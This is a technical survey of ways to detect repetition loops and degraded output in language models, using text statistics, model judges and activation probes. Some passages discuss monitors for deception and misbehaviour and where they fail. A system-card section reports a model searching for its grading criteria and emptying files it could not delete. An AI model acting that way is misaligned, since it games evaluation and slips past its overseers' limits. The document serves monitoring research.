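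A language identification program catches an English answer that switches to German halfway through, which a script check would miss, but a few German words in a long English answer barely change its overall score. The operator can test each sentence separately, but short sentences give the program less evidence, and names, code and quotations can mislead it. Like a script check, the program needs an exemption for translation requests, and it can't detect garbled text made up of English words.

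### Why the alarm comes late

A measure of repetition rises only after text starts to repeat. If a loop consists of a 300-token paragraph, every n-gram in the first copy can be new, and the count starts to rise only with the second copy. Confidence also rises late, because the model assigns unusually high probability to the next token only once it has a previous copy to follow. De Negri and colleagues place the onset at the first token of the first copy, before either signal would rise. They found that none of these simple rules warned before the onset much more often than random alarms did.

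The monitor's delay also depends on how much text it measures. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens without repeating any pair, then falls into the cat loop. Seq-rep-2 reaches 0.5 after about 1,000 tokens of looping if it is calculated over the whole response, but after about 130 if it is calculated over the last 256 tokens.

A shorter window reacts faster but makes healthy text harder to tell from a loop. For a few dozen tokens, a healthy response that copies a formula can look as repetitive and as confident as a loop. De Negri and colleagues measured this effect on Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, with thresholds that allowed an alarm on at most 1% of healthy responses. Seq-rep-4 flagged 12% of the tokens inside loops with a 32-token window and 81% with a 1,024-token window.

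Entropy worked best with medium-length windows. It flagged 2% of loop tokens with a 64-token window, 67% with 256 tokens and 37% with 2,048. On Llama-3.1-8B, it flagged at most 4% with any window.

### Length, and a case from production

The crudest check measures the length of a response and raises an alarm when it reaches the token limit. Most loops run until that limit, so the check catches nearly all of them, but only after the service has generated every token. It misses loops that stop by themselves and flags normal responses that needed more room. These false alarms matter for reasoning models because their normal answers can be very long.

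Running time can stand in for output length, and a long run is sometimes the first sign of repetition that anyone notices. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system at Shenzhen Sunline Tech that explains banking software code. A normal run took about 28 minutes. In one configuration, 8 of 10 runs took 100 to 160 minutes, and in another, 3 of 4 took 40 to 70 minutes. The logs showed that the model was repeating itself until it reached the token limit.

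Wang and colleagues found three patterns, and each would need a different check:

- When the model listed business rules, it repeated whole rules under new numbers. Rules 11 to 16 in their example combine two types of request with three types of account restriction. Rule 17 is rule 11 again, and the cycle continues from there. The changing numbers defeat an exact match of the whole line, but an n-gram count would find the repeated wording.
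- When the model listed the functions that a piece of code calls, it wrote one function name over and over, with a few others in between. A prompt for this task, printed in the paper, asks for each call only once, so a check for any duplicate line would have been enough.
- When the model wrote code for flowcharts, it ended with a long run of "endif", the word that closes a conditional block. A deeply nested flowchart legitimately ends with many of these. A better check would compare the number of "endif" lines with the number of blocks that the model had opened.

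The system used greedy decoding, and 17 of 22 baseline runs (77.3%) had loops. Beam search with five candidate texts still produced loops in 6 of 10 runs when it could continue after finding five complete texts. When Wang and colleagues set the search to stop once it had found five, none of 20 runs had a loop, and the average time fell from 91.9 minutes to 27.8. Beam search needed about five times as much memory as greedy decoding for the model's stored context.

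They also tried a presence penalty, which lowers the probability of any token that has already appeared. As Raschka explains, the deduction is the same however often the token has occurred, whereas a frequency penalty grows with the count. A presence penalty of 1.2 removed all loops from 30 business-rule tasks but did not work for the other two patterns. Without the penalty, the same 30 tasks had produced 4 loops in one run and 9 in another, so differences of a few cases mean little. At 2.0, human reviewers rated the rules 5% worse than without a penalty.

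The last remedy was to train the model further on pairs of answers, one correct and one with 2, 4, 8 or 16 repeats. Loops disappeared from the business rules, where they had affected up to 30% of test cases, and from the flowcharts, where they had affected up to 45%. For function calls, the reported rate fell from 60% to 2%. With 25 test cases, a 2% share isn't possible, so the figure must come from some other way of counting. For beam search, the paper reports loops and running times but not whether the explanations were correct.

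Wang and colleagues leave real-time detection to future work and recommend watching processing times and logging samples of output in the meantime. The documentation for vLLM, the open-source serving software they used, now describes a built-in repetition detector, which is off by default. The operator sets the shortest and longest pattern to look for, in tokens, and how many times it must repeat (at least two). The detector misses loops over passages longer than that maximum length.

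None of these statistics reliably detects quiet degradation. For example, the wrong answer in "17 × 24 = 418" is similar to the correct one, 408, in length, variety and language, and a model can assign high probability to a wrong digit.

### Model judges

A model judge processes the meaning of the text, so it can assess whether each repeat adds anything, which counting cannot do.

De Negri and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge repetition loops, with instructions for distinguishing them from legitimate repetition. Repetition is legitimate if deleting every occurrence of a pattern except the first would lose information needed for the task. The ten shops pass this test, because deleting nine lines would remove nine towns. The banking rules fail it from rule 17 on. A search that tries 41, 42 and 43 in turn is legitimate unless it returns to values already tried or stops advancing.

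The instructions also cover repetition that the user requested. Thirty copies of a sentence for a handwriting sheet are correct, but the judge should flag a response that runs well past the requested number. It should not fail a response just because it breaks off mid-word, since the token limit cuts off healthy and looping text alike. If it finds a loop, it must quote the place where the pattern first appears so that a program can locate the onset. When people checked the verdicts, most of the ones they overturned concerned enumerations that were still adding useful content.

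In principle, a judge can also catch the paraphrased loop about even numbers, because the deletion test doesn't depend on wording. Quiet degradation is harder to catch. To reject 418 as the product of 17 and 24, the judge has to work out the answer itself, so its ability limits which errors it can detect. Like a human reader, it also can't tell from one wrong answer that the model has become worse.

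The main obstacle is the amount of computation a judge requires. To check a finished response of 4,096 tokens, it has to process the whole response plus the prompt. If it checks the response every 256 tokens during generation, it makes 16 calls and processes 34,816 response tokens, unless the serving software can reuse work from earlier calls. An operator can save money by sending the judge only the responses flagged by a statistic that takes little compute, or only those that reached the token limit, as De Negri and colleagues did. The judge can then correct false alarms, but it never receives the failures that the statistic missed.

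Cost also limits the choice of judge. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of judges that look for misbehaviour by other models, concentrates on models priced below \$10 per million output tokens because more expensive ones are hard to afford in practice. The judges' miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Some rarely flagged harmless output, while others, including two versions of Llama 3.1, flagged much of it. These rates are for misbehaviour rather than degraded text, so they don't carry over to loops, but the wide spread suggests that an operator should test a particular model before relying on it.

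Martin and Roger, in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), found that frontier models used as judges of coding agents miss more in long transcripts than in short ones. The effect may vary heavily by judge. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitor models were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their results on short sessions did not predict the drop.

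Neither study tested repetition loops, which may be easier to find because they usually fill the end of a response. To keep its input short, a judge could receive just the prompt and the last thousand tokens. It could then detect a sentence repeated 200 times, but not a list that repeats towns named 3,000 tokens earlier, because its input would not include the earlier mentions.

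## Activation monitors and what they miss

An activation monitor can draw on the whole context, unlike a judge given a shortened input, because the model has already processed all of it to produce each token. Reusing that work means the monitor needs very little extra compute, but what it catches depends on which failures its builders anticipated.

### From activations to a score

A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of model layers. Each model layer adds two corrections to every vector, one from an attention mechanism that brings in information from earlier tokens and one from a small neural network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write this as

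$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

where $h_t^l$ is the vector for token $t$ after model layer $l$. Most probes read this vector. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has 62 model layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers, so every token produces more than 333,000 of these activations. After the last model layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for the next token.

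A linear probe usually reads one model layer. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the vector had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of 0.5. The sum would be 1 and the score 0.73.

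To find the weights, researchers collect examples of the failure and of healthy text, run the model on them, and save the activations with their labels. A training program then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which is $-\log s$ for a failing example with score $s$ and $-\log(1-s)$ for a healthy one. The penalty for a failing example is 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.30 if it scores 0.1. The model itself doesn't change. Researchers often repeat this for several layers and keep the one that works best on separate data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B this way in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

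Their probes screened for conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes performed about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. That figure holds only if the operator is already running the monitored model and can read its activations.

### Features instead of a trained probe

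A single number in an activation often plays a part in several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activation down into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

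Here $x$ is the activation, $f(x)$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation from those features. The function $\sigma$ usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and penalizes the use of many features.

This training doesn't require labelled failures. Researchers work out afterwards what a feature represents, for instance by reading the texts on which it is most active. A monitor can then raise an alarm when a feature's activation passes a threshold, but someone still has to choose which feature to monitor.

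Some features inside language models are linked to repetition. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised individual features in three open models to 1.5 to 2 times their normal level and measured how repetitive the output became. They found "repetition features" in the middle and final layers of all three models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) reports a similar result for single neurons. In 1,000 texts from Gemma-2B, the average activation of four such neurons rose as repetition continued.

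The activations therefore contain a signal that a monitor could use. But Yao and colleagues tested whether their features cause repetition, not how reliably those features detect it.

### A probe for a different target

Operators mostly build activation monitors to detect deception or harmful requests. A probe trained for this responds to whatever distinguished its training examples, so looping output raises its score only if it happens to change the activations in the same direction.

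In a space of 5,376 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.014, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Real activations aren't random, so the overlap between a deception probe's direction and the activations during a loop could be larger. It could also be negative, in which case the loop would lower the probe's score.

The closest available test used several kinds of deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three datasets and ran each probe on the other two. One dataset had answers that were false because the prompt asked for falsehoods, another had deceptive characters in role-play, and the third had answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. The AUROC values for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 were:

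| Training data | False answers | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on and mostly no better than chance on the others. A value of 0.15 means the probe gave the honest example the higher score 85% of the time. Kumar also retrained the probes at the best model layer for the new data, in case they had been reading the wrong one, but this didn't help.

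If a deception probe doesn't work on other kinds of deception, there is little reason to expect it to detect loops. This is an inference, because Kumar did not run the probes on looping text. Transfer also wasn't always poor, since the role-play probe in the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the other two datasets.

In 29% to 41% of Kumar's examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly even though the prompt told it to lie. The probes distinguished these examples from honest ones just as well as they distinguished real lies. Their scores apparently depended on the instruction to deceive, not on whether the answer was false. A model that makes an honest arithmetic mistake has received no such instruction, so this kind of probe would probably miss the mistake.

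### Text unlike the training examples

A probe can also miss its intended target if new text differs from its training examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests, using one collection of ordinary instructions and one of harmful ones. On held-out requests from the same collections, accuracy was above 98% for every model. On two other collections of harmful requests, the detection rate fell to between 0% and 43%. In one case, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B with 99.4% accuracy on the held-out requests detected only 0.4% of the new ones.

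To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. The probes had learned the typical wording of harmful requests in the training data. They also reacted to individual words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. A probe trained on such narrow data can therefore behave much like a keyword scanner.

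Other studies show that broader training data prevents much of this failure. Kumar found that deception probes trained only on plain text dropped to chance on the largest model when the answers imitated styles such as pirate talk. When the training data included four styles, the probes' average AUROC on four other styles was 0.98. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on artificial conversations with varied tones, lengths and languages, and removed examples that could be identified from a few telltale words. The probes' mean AUROC on six datasets from other sources was above 0.91.

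Even then, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of other cases. The best language-model monitor detected 55%. The probe improved significantly with as few as 32 added labelled examples from the setting where it would run.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) suggest why some probes transfer poorly in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. The directions a probe weights most heavily seem to encode surface features of its training source, while other directions encode the difference between honesty and deception more abstractly. When restricted to a small, well-chosen set of directions, a probe performed nearly as well on new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Poor transfer therefore comes at least partly from how researchers train probes, since the useful signal is often present in the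 activations.

None of these experiments used loops or garbled text. Both are likely to be further from a typical training set than a new style of request, because people rarely write that way. Repetition can also change activations drastically. Models normally give the first token of a text unusually high attention, and certain neurons make its vector exceptionally large. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that when a single token is repeated many times, the vectors of the repeated tokens grow in the same way as the run gets longer.

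This happens because attention takes a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose 10 other tokens come before 990 copies of one token. If all the weights were equal, the other tokens would contribute 1% of the average. Real weights differ, but only within limits, so the other tokens' share still approaches zero as the copies accumulate. Because all the copies contribute the same content, the average approaches what the token would produce by itself at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that the model's final representation of the last copy converges to that of the token alone.

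A probe that has never processed such vectors could score them very high or very low, depending on its weights. Some probes rescale the vector first, which removes the effect of its size but not its direction. The proof covers only a single repeated token, and a loop over whole sentences may affect activations less.

De Negri and colleagues trained probes on looping responses and showed that probes can learn to recognise loops. The misses described here concern probes without that training.

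### Short failures in long text

A probe produces one score per token, while an operator often needs one alarm per response. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but a long healthy stretch can then hide a short failure. Suppose a response has 4,000 tokens, including a garbled passage of 40. The probe's weighted sum, before it is converted to a score, is 3 for each garbled token and −2 for every other token. The average is −1.95, which gives a score of 0.125, compared with 0.119 for a completely healthy response. If the monitor instead averages over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, the garbled passage scores 0.95.

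*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in probes that Google was developing to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts and placed such requests in prompts that also contained entire code repositories.

| Way of combining token scores | Missed requests, short prompts | Missed requests, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
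|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token window, with attention weights | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |

Taking a maximum makes the monitor more likely to catch a short passage, but also more likely to flag a harmless one. The last row shows the second effect. The best method also depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues got better results from averages than from maxima, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation.

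Activation monitors therefore catch some kinds of degraded output more easily than others. A loop that runs to the token limit fills most of the response, so even the probe's average score across the response should change if the probe responds to looping at all. A few garbled words in a long answer are much easier to miss.

A monitor can miss degraded output because of which tokens it reads, even before it averages any scores. Kramár and colleagues studied probes that read only the user's prompt, so those probes cannot react to anything in the response. Kumar's probes read only the last token of the response, so a garbled phrase in the middle affects the score only if it still influences the activations at the end. An operator who checks every 256th token to save work has about a 16% chance of reading even one token of a 40-token garbled passage.

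### Faults after the activations

Some faults arise at a point that an activation monitor doesn't read. The following argument is inferred from the order of steps in generation, not from experiments.

The model computes its activations before the decoding rule picks each token. Suppose a software fault makes the rule pick a Thai character to which the model assigned a probability of 0.0001. The activations at that step are identical to those in a run without the fault, so no monitor that reads them can detect the wrong character. At the next step, the character is part of the context and changes the activations, so a suitable probe might react to it, much as it would if the user had typed the character.

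The later effects may be weak. If the fault repeatedly picks the second-best token, each token is plausible by itself. The model then continues from slightly worse text, and its activations may resemble those for any mediocre passage.

A fault even later in the process could leave no trace in the activations. For example, if the program that turns tokens into characters corrupts some of them, the model still continues from the correct tokens, so its activations stay normal while the user reads garbled text. A script check on the text the user receives might catch the fault.

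Token-selection faults do happen in practice, and one affected Anthropic's service in 2025.

### What activations add to the text

It may seem that an activation monitor has access to information that the text doesn't contain. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that this isn't so if the text monitor has the full context. Let $O$ be everything the model has received and written so far, $A$ the activations, and $Y$ whether the response fails. A fixed model computes its activations from the context, so $A = f(O)$. It follows that

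$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

The left side is the information that $A$ gives about $Y$ to someone who already knows $O$. Any rule $h$ that raises an alarm from the activations is also a rule on the text, $h(f(O))$, so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible activation monitor.

The best possible text monitor may be impractical, however, because it might have to run the monitored model again to apply the rule $h(f(O))$. An n-gram counter can't do that, while a probe gets the result with little extra computation. Gao therefore treats a probe's advantage over a particular text monitor as evidence that the signal is easier to read from activations, not that the model holds information absent from its context.

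The argument also shows why a probe would normally miss quiet degradation. Detecting it requires a comparison with the model's earlier quality, which normally isn't in the context and so isn't in the activations either. Detecting a single wrong product in a multiplication problem doesn't require that comparison, because the question determines the correct answer.

Gao's result requires that $O$ include everything that went into the activations. If a text monitor receives only the response, but the model also had hidden instructions and earlier messages, a probe has access to more information than the monitor. A hardware or numerical fault might be another exception, because the activations would then depend on the fault as well as the context. Gao doesn't test this possibility, which follows from the assumptions of the proof.

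### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, describes large-scale activation monitoring. The monitoring covered transcripts from post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, and did not cover user traffic.

The company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated process then used pairs of contrasting examples to find features for a list of concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. Staff added other features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

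Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. It flagged a transcript if that activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A system based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as text that merely discussed deception. After another filter for worrying behaviour, people read the most concerning clusters.

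In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria for grading its work, and a "strategic manipulation" feature activated. In another, a software bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame flagged that transcript. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the pipeline revealed.

Using the maximum protects this pipeline from dilution, but the listed concepts don't include repetition or garbled text. The pipeline would flag a loop only if the loop activated a feature chosen for some other purpose and then passed filters designed to find misbehaviour. It was also run only on a sample of transcripts. McKenzie and colleagues mention the general risk that a monitor will have blind spots if its designers overlook a relevant concept.

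Of the listed concepts, distress is the most likely to catch a repetitive failure. The system card describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning leads to one word or number but the model writes another, notices the error, and repeats it on the next attempt. The text often expresses frustration. The model usually recovers but sometimes gives up and returns an empty answer. Anthropic earlier blamed training tasks with wrongly labelled answers. It now also suspects memorised sequences, because thrashing can affect things like variable names in code.

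Anthropic derived directions associated with emotions by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions. Across 40 examples of thrashing, the average activation along directions labelled "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when the model recovered. Activation along directions for calm and contentment showed the opposite pattern.

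A similar pattern appeared when a command-line tool returned no output and the model tried 847 times to get around the problem. Activation along the "frustrated" direction peaked during the first dozen or so failed commands, and an alarm at that point could have prevented most of the later attempts. However, the model also wrote comments such as "This is getting desperate" in its code, so a text monitor could have caught the problem too.

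These results show that some repetitive failures have an internal signature, but they don't show how well a monitor could use it to detect them. Anthropic averaged over cases it already knew to be thrashing, and the card reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, or about 100 in a million. If a monitor flagged 1% of those million transcripts and caught every case, only about 100 of its 10,000 flags would be thrashing. The signature may also depend on the model's frustrated comments about its own failure. A response that repeats a museum's opening hours 200 times contains no such comments, so there is less reason to expect the same signal.

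## Probes trained to detect repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues measured how many ordinary repetition loops an activation monitor would catch. They trained probes on looping responses from three open models and compared the probes with simple rules under the same limit on false alarms.

### How the experiment worked

The models were the instruction-following versions of Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each answered 3,630 prompts ten times at temperature 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The prompts came from seven collections on mathematics, programming, medicine and general instructions. Five collections supplied the data for training, setting thresholds and the main test. The researchers reserved the other two, on competitive programming and medical reasoning, for a test on unfamiliar prompts.

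A response counted as a loop only if the repetition continued until the token limit. Human reviewers checked Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on the test data. They upheld 97% to 99% of the loops it reported, depending on the model, and moved the onset in 8% to 26% of the loops they confirmed. In the main test, 116 Apertus responses (3.2%), 284 Llama responses (7.8%) and 315 Mistral responses (8.6%) looped.

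To train the probes, the researchers marked a token as failing if it was inside a loop or among the 256 tokens before one began, so that the probes would learn to react before the text repeats. Including the earlier tokens helped somewhat. Apertus probes trained only on the loops themselves gave an early warning for at most 58% of the loops they flagged, compared with 66% for the design the researchers chose.

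The researchers set each probe's threshold to allow alarms on at most 5% of healthy responses. They did the same for six simple rules, including the repetition and confidence measures described earlier.

### Why AUROC can't measure early warning

A monitor can classify a finished response, detect a loop in progress, or warn before one starts. AUROC, as researchers usually compute it, measures only how well a monitor classifies finished responses, because it uses each response's highest token score regardless of where that token appears.

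A detector can have a high AUROC without giving any early warning. A rule based only on response length had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, even though it raises an alarm only at the 4,096-token limit, which is too late to warn. Its median alarm came roughly 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the loop began. The rule classifies well because almost all the responses that reached the limit were loops. Reviewers read 1,024 responses across both tests, and 1,001 of them were loops.

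Even random scores had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because a longer response has more chances to get a high score. If every token gets an independent random score, the highest score in a response of $a$ tokens is higher than the highest in one of $b$ tokens with probability $a/(a+b)$. For a loop of 4,096 tokens and a healthy answer of 500, the probability is 89%.

De Negri and colleagues also rearranged the scores of real Apertus probes without changing their AUROC. When they kept only the highest score in each response, 1% to 2% of the first alarms came before the onset, compared with 95% to 96% when they shuffled the scores within each response. Nobody could run the shuffled version, because it moves scores from the end of a response to the beginning, but AUROC doesn't distinguish it from a usable monitor.

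On Apertus, AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the probes differed widely in how many of the last 256 tokens before a loop they flagged. The share was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. An operator who picks a probe by AUROC may therefore pick one that gives poor warning of a loop.

### Detection and early warning

The table compares two kinds of probe with a text statistic and random alarms. A frozen probe reads the activations the model already computes, while an adapted probe reads a modified copy of the model. The text statistic is seq-rep-n, the share of repeated word sequences in a window of recent tokens. The early-warning rate is the share of flagged loops in which the first alarm came before the onset. Among the text statistics that flagged at least 90% of loops, seq-rep-n had the highest early-warning rate on every model except Llama, where the difference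 was negligible.

| Model | Monitor | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Random alarms | 32% | 25% | 985 tokens after onset |
| | Text statistic | 93% | 30% | 148 after |
| | Frozen probe | 100% | 66% | 172 before |
| | Adapted probe | 100% | 70% | 214 before |
| Llama | Random alarms | 29% | 34% | 632 after |
| | Text statistic | 99% | 36% | 231 after |
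| | Frozen probe | 100% | 59% | 137 before |
| | Adapted probe | 100% | 66% | 236 before |
| Mistral | Random alarms | 35% | 17% | 1,254 after |
| | Text statistic | 100% | 20% | 192 after |
| | Frozen probe | 99% | 26% | 108 after |
| | Adapted probe | 99% | 31% | 76 after |

The random alarms show how many early warnings come from luck. If a loop starts at token 1,024 of 4,096, an alarm at a random position precedes it a quarter of the time. The text statistic did only slightly better than the random alarms on each model. The frozen probes did much better on Apertus and Llama, and somewhat better on Mistral.

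The result on Mistral may be weak partly because its loops start early. The length rule's delays imply a median onset near token 410, compared with about 820 for Apertus and 1,140 for Llama. The activations may also contain no clear sign of a loop until it begins, since the Mistral probes flagged the last 256 tokens before the onset about as often as earlier tokens.

The probes have little or no advantage over text statistics for detecting loops. The text statistic flagged 88% of the tokens inside loops on Apertus, 87% on Llama and 94% on Mistral, while the frozen probe flagged 87%, 64% and 57%. Another text statistic, rep/ℓ, raised an alarm on nearly every loop in all three models. *LoopGuard* also reports that moderate changes to its text thresholds made little difference. An operator who only wants to know whether a response is looping can count repeated words and doesn't need access to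 activations.

Warning before a loop starts also saves little extra computing. A typical Apertus loop runs for about 3,280 tokens. Stopping the response when the text statistic triggers an alarm, about 150 tokens into the loop, already avoids about 95% of them. The main benefit of an earlier alarm is that the user need not see the start of the loop. De Negri and colleagues did not test what happens when a service stops, restarts or redirects a response after a warning, and stopping 172 tokens before the onset might also discard useful text.

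The lead times also depend on defining the onset as the start of the first copy. If the model repeats a 300-token paragraph, an alarm 108 tokens after the onset still comes before the second copy. Some of the late alarms on Mistral may therefore be early enough to spare the user any repetition.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A 5% limit is generous for a service where few responses loop. In the main Apertus test, the frozen probe flagged about 200 healthy responses along with the 116 loops. A stricter limit reduces early warning much more than detection. These are the frozen probes' early-warning rates at three limits:

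| Model | 1% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 43% | 66% | 75% |
| Llama | 18% | 59% | 72% |
| Mistral | 8% | 26% | 38% |

At the 1% limit, the same probes still detected 98% of loops on Apertus, 97% on Llama and 89% on Mistral, though usually after the loop had started. Requiring 16 or 64 consecutive flagged tokens before an alarm, with the threshold lowered to match, didn't make the first alarm come earlier.

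Loosening the limit to 10% shrinks the frozen probe's advantage over text statistics on one model, Llama. There, the probe warned before 72% of loops, compared with just over half for seq-rep-n and rep/ℓ and 37% for random alarms.

### Unfamiliar prompts

On the two reserved collections, the frozen probes still detected 96% to 100% of loops, but the early-warning rate fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The Mistral rate is below the 20% that random alarms achieved.

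The threshold may explain much of this fall. The frozen probes raised alarms on only about 0.3% of healthy responses in these collections, far below the 5% limit, so the thresholds were much stricter than intended. In the main test, a 1% limit lowered the early-warning rates to 43%, 18% and 8%, close to the rates on unfamiliar prompts. An operator might recover some early warning by resetting the threshold using healthy responses to the new kind of prompt, without new examples of loops. De Negri and colleagues did not try this.

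The loops in the reserved collections are also less varied than they seem. Programming prompts produced 23 of the 24 Apertus loops and 128 of the 129 Mistral loops. Only Llama looped often on medical questions. An adapted Llama probe warned before 95% of the programming loops it flagged, but before only 2% of the medical ones.

### What adapters add

A frozen linear probe can use only what is easy to read from the model's activations. De Negri and colleagues therefore also trained low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to the model's weights, together with the probe. An adapter replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

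$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, training then adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapters reshape the activations so that a linear probe can separate looping responses more easily.

The model that writes the answer must remain unchanged, so the adapted probe needs its own copy of the adapted layers. For a probe at layer 15 of a 32-layer model, running this copy repeats about half of the model's computation.

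In return, the adapted probe flags more tokens. The share it flagged of the last 256 tokens before the onset rose from 19% to 52% on Apertus, from 9% to 49% on Llama and from 3% to 15% on Mistral. The early-warning rate rose by just 4 to 6 percentage points, because only a response's first alarm before the onset counts toward it.

Many of the added flags were also far from the loop. On Apertus, the share of tokens flagged more than 256 tokens before the onset rose from 6% to 35%. These early flags might mean that the activations already indicate which responses will loop, but they might also reflect length. On Apertus and Llama, a loop usually begins after the point where a healthy response would have ended, so a probe can do well partly by reacting to length. All the probes flagged healthy responses more as the responses got longer. On Llama, the adapted probes eventually flagged long healthy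 responses as often as they flagged looping responses well before the loop. On Apertus they did not, at least in the first 2,048 tokens of healthy responses, so length explains less of the early flagging there.

Adapters helped more on the unfamiliar prompts. The adapted Apertus probe warned before almost all of the 24 loops, with a median lead of 633 tokens. One adapted Mistral probe averaged 73% across three training runs, but the runs varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

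### Earlier loop detectors

Earlier studies also detected loops from activations, but tested their detectors differently. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear classifier on reasoning models' last-layer activations at each blank line to predict whether the preceding paragraph was useless repetition. To label the training data, the researchers used a separate text-embedding model to compare each paragraph's meaning with that of earlier ones, then marked everything after the start of sustained repetition as failing. This comparison is too slow to run during generation, whereas the classifier reads only one token per paragraph.

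On a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier was 90% to 94% accurate at temperature 0 across four sets of questions. At temperature 0.6, its accuracy on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 90% to 78%, and its AUROC from 0.96 to 0.80. It held up much better on the other sets.

Unlike De Negri and colleagues, Xie and colleagues tested what happens after an alarm. Their system cuts the response where sustained repetition begins, adds a prompt to continue, and gives the model a fixed number of additional tokens. On graduate-level science questions at temperature 0, this shortened the Qwen responses by 54%, but the share of correct answers fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. At temperature 0.6, it shortened them by 14% without changing the share of correct answers. Some responses looped again after the cut.

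*Circular Reasoning* describes a detector that aims to warn before reasoning models repeat whole sentences. It doesn't cover loops of digits, such as an endlessly recurring decimal. A linear classifier scores the average activation of each sentence, and the detector accumulates the scores:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of sentence $i$ and $r$ is the average score in healthy text. If $r$ is −1 and four sentences score −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, the running total after each sentence is 0, 0.5, 2 and 4. A single unusual sentence barely raises the total, but a series of them raises it much more. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

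Across eight models, the detector warned before the repetition in 64% to 76% of loops, with an average lead of about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. But it also raised alarms on 24% to 34% of healthy responses. A detector with that many false alarms will also flag some looping responses early by chance, so some of the early warnings may be unrelated to the coming loop. A comparison with random alarms would show how many, but the evaluation did not include one.

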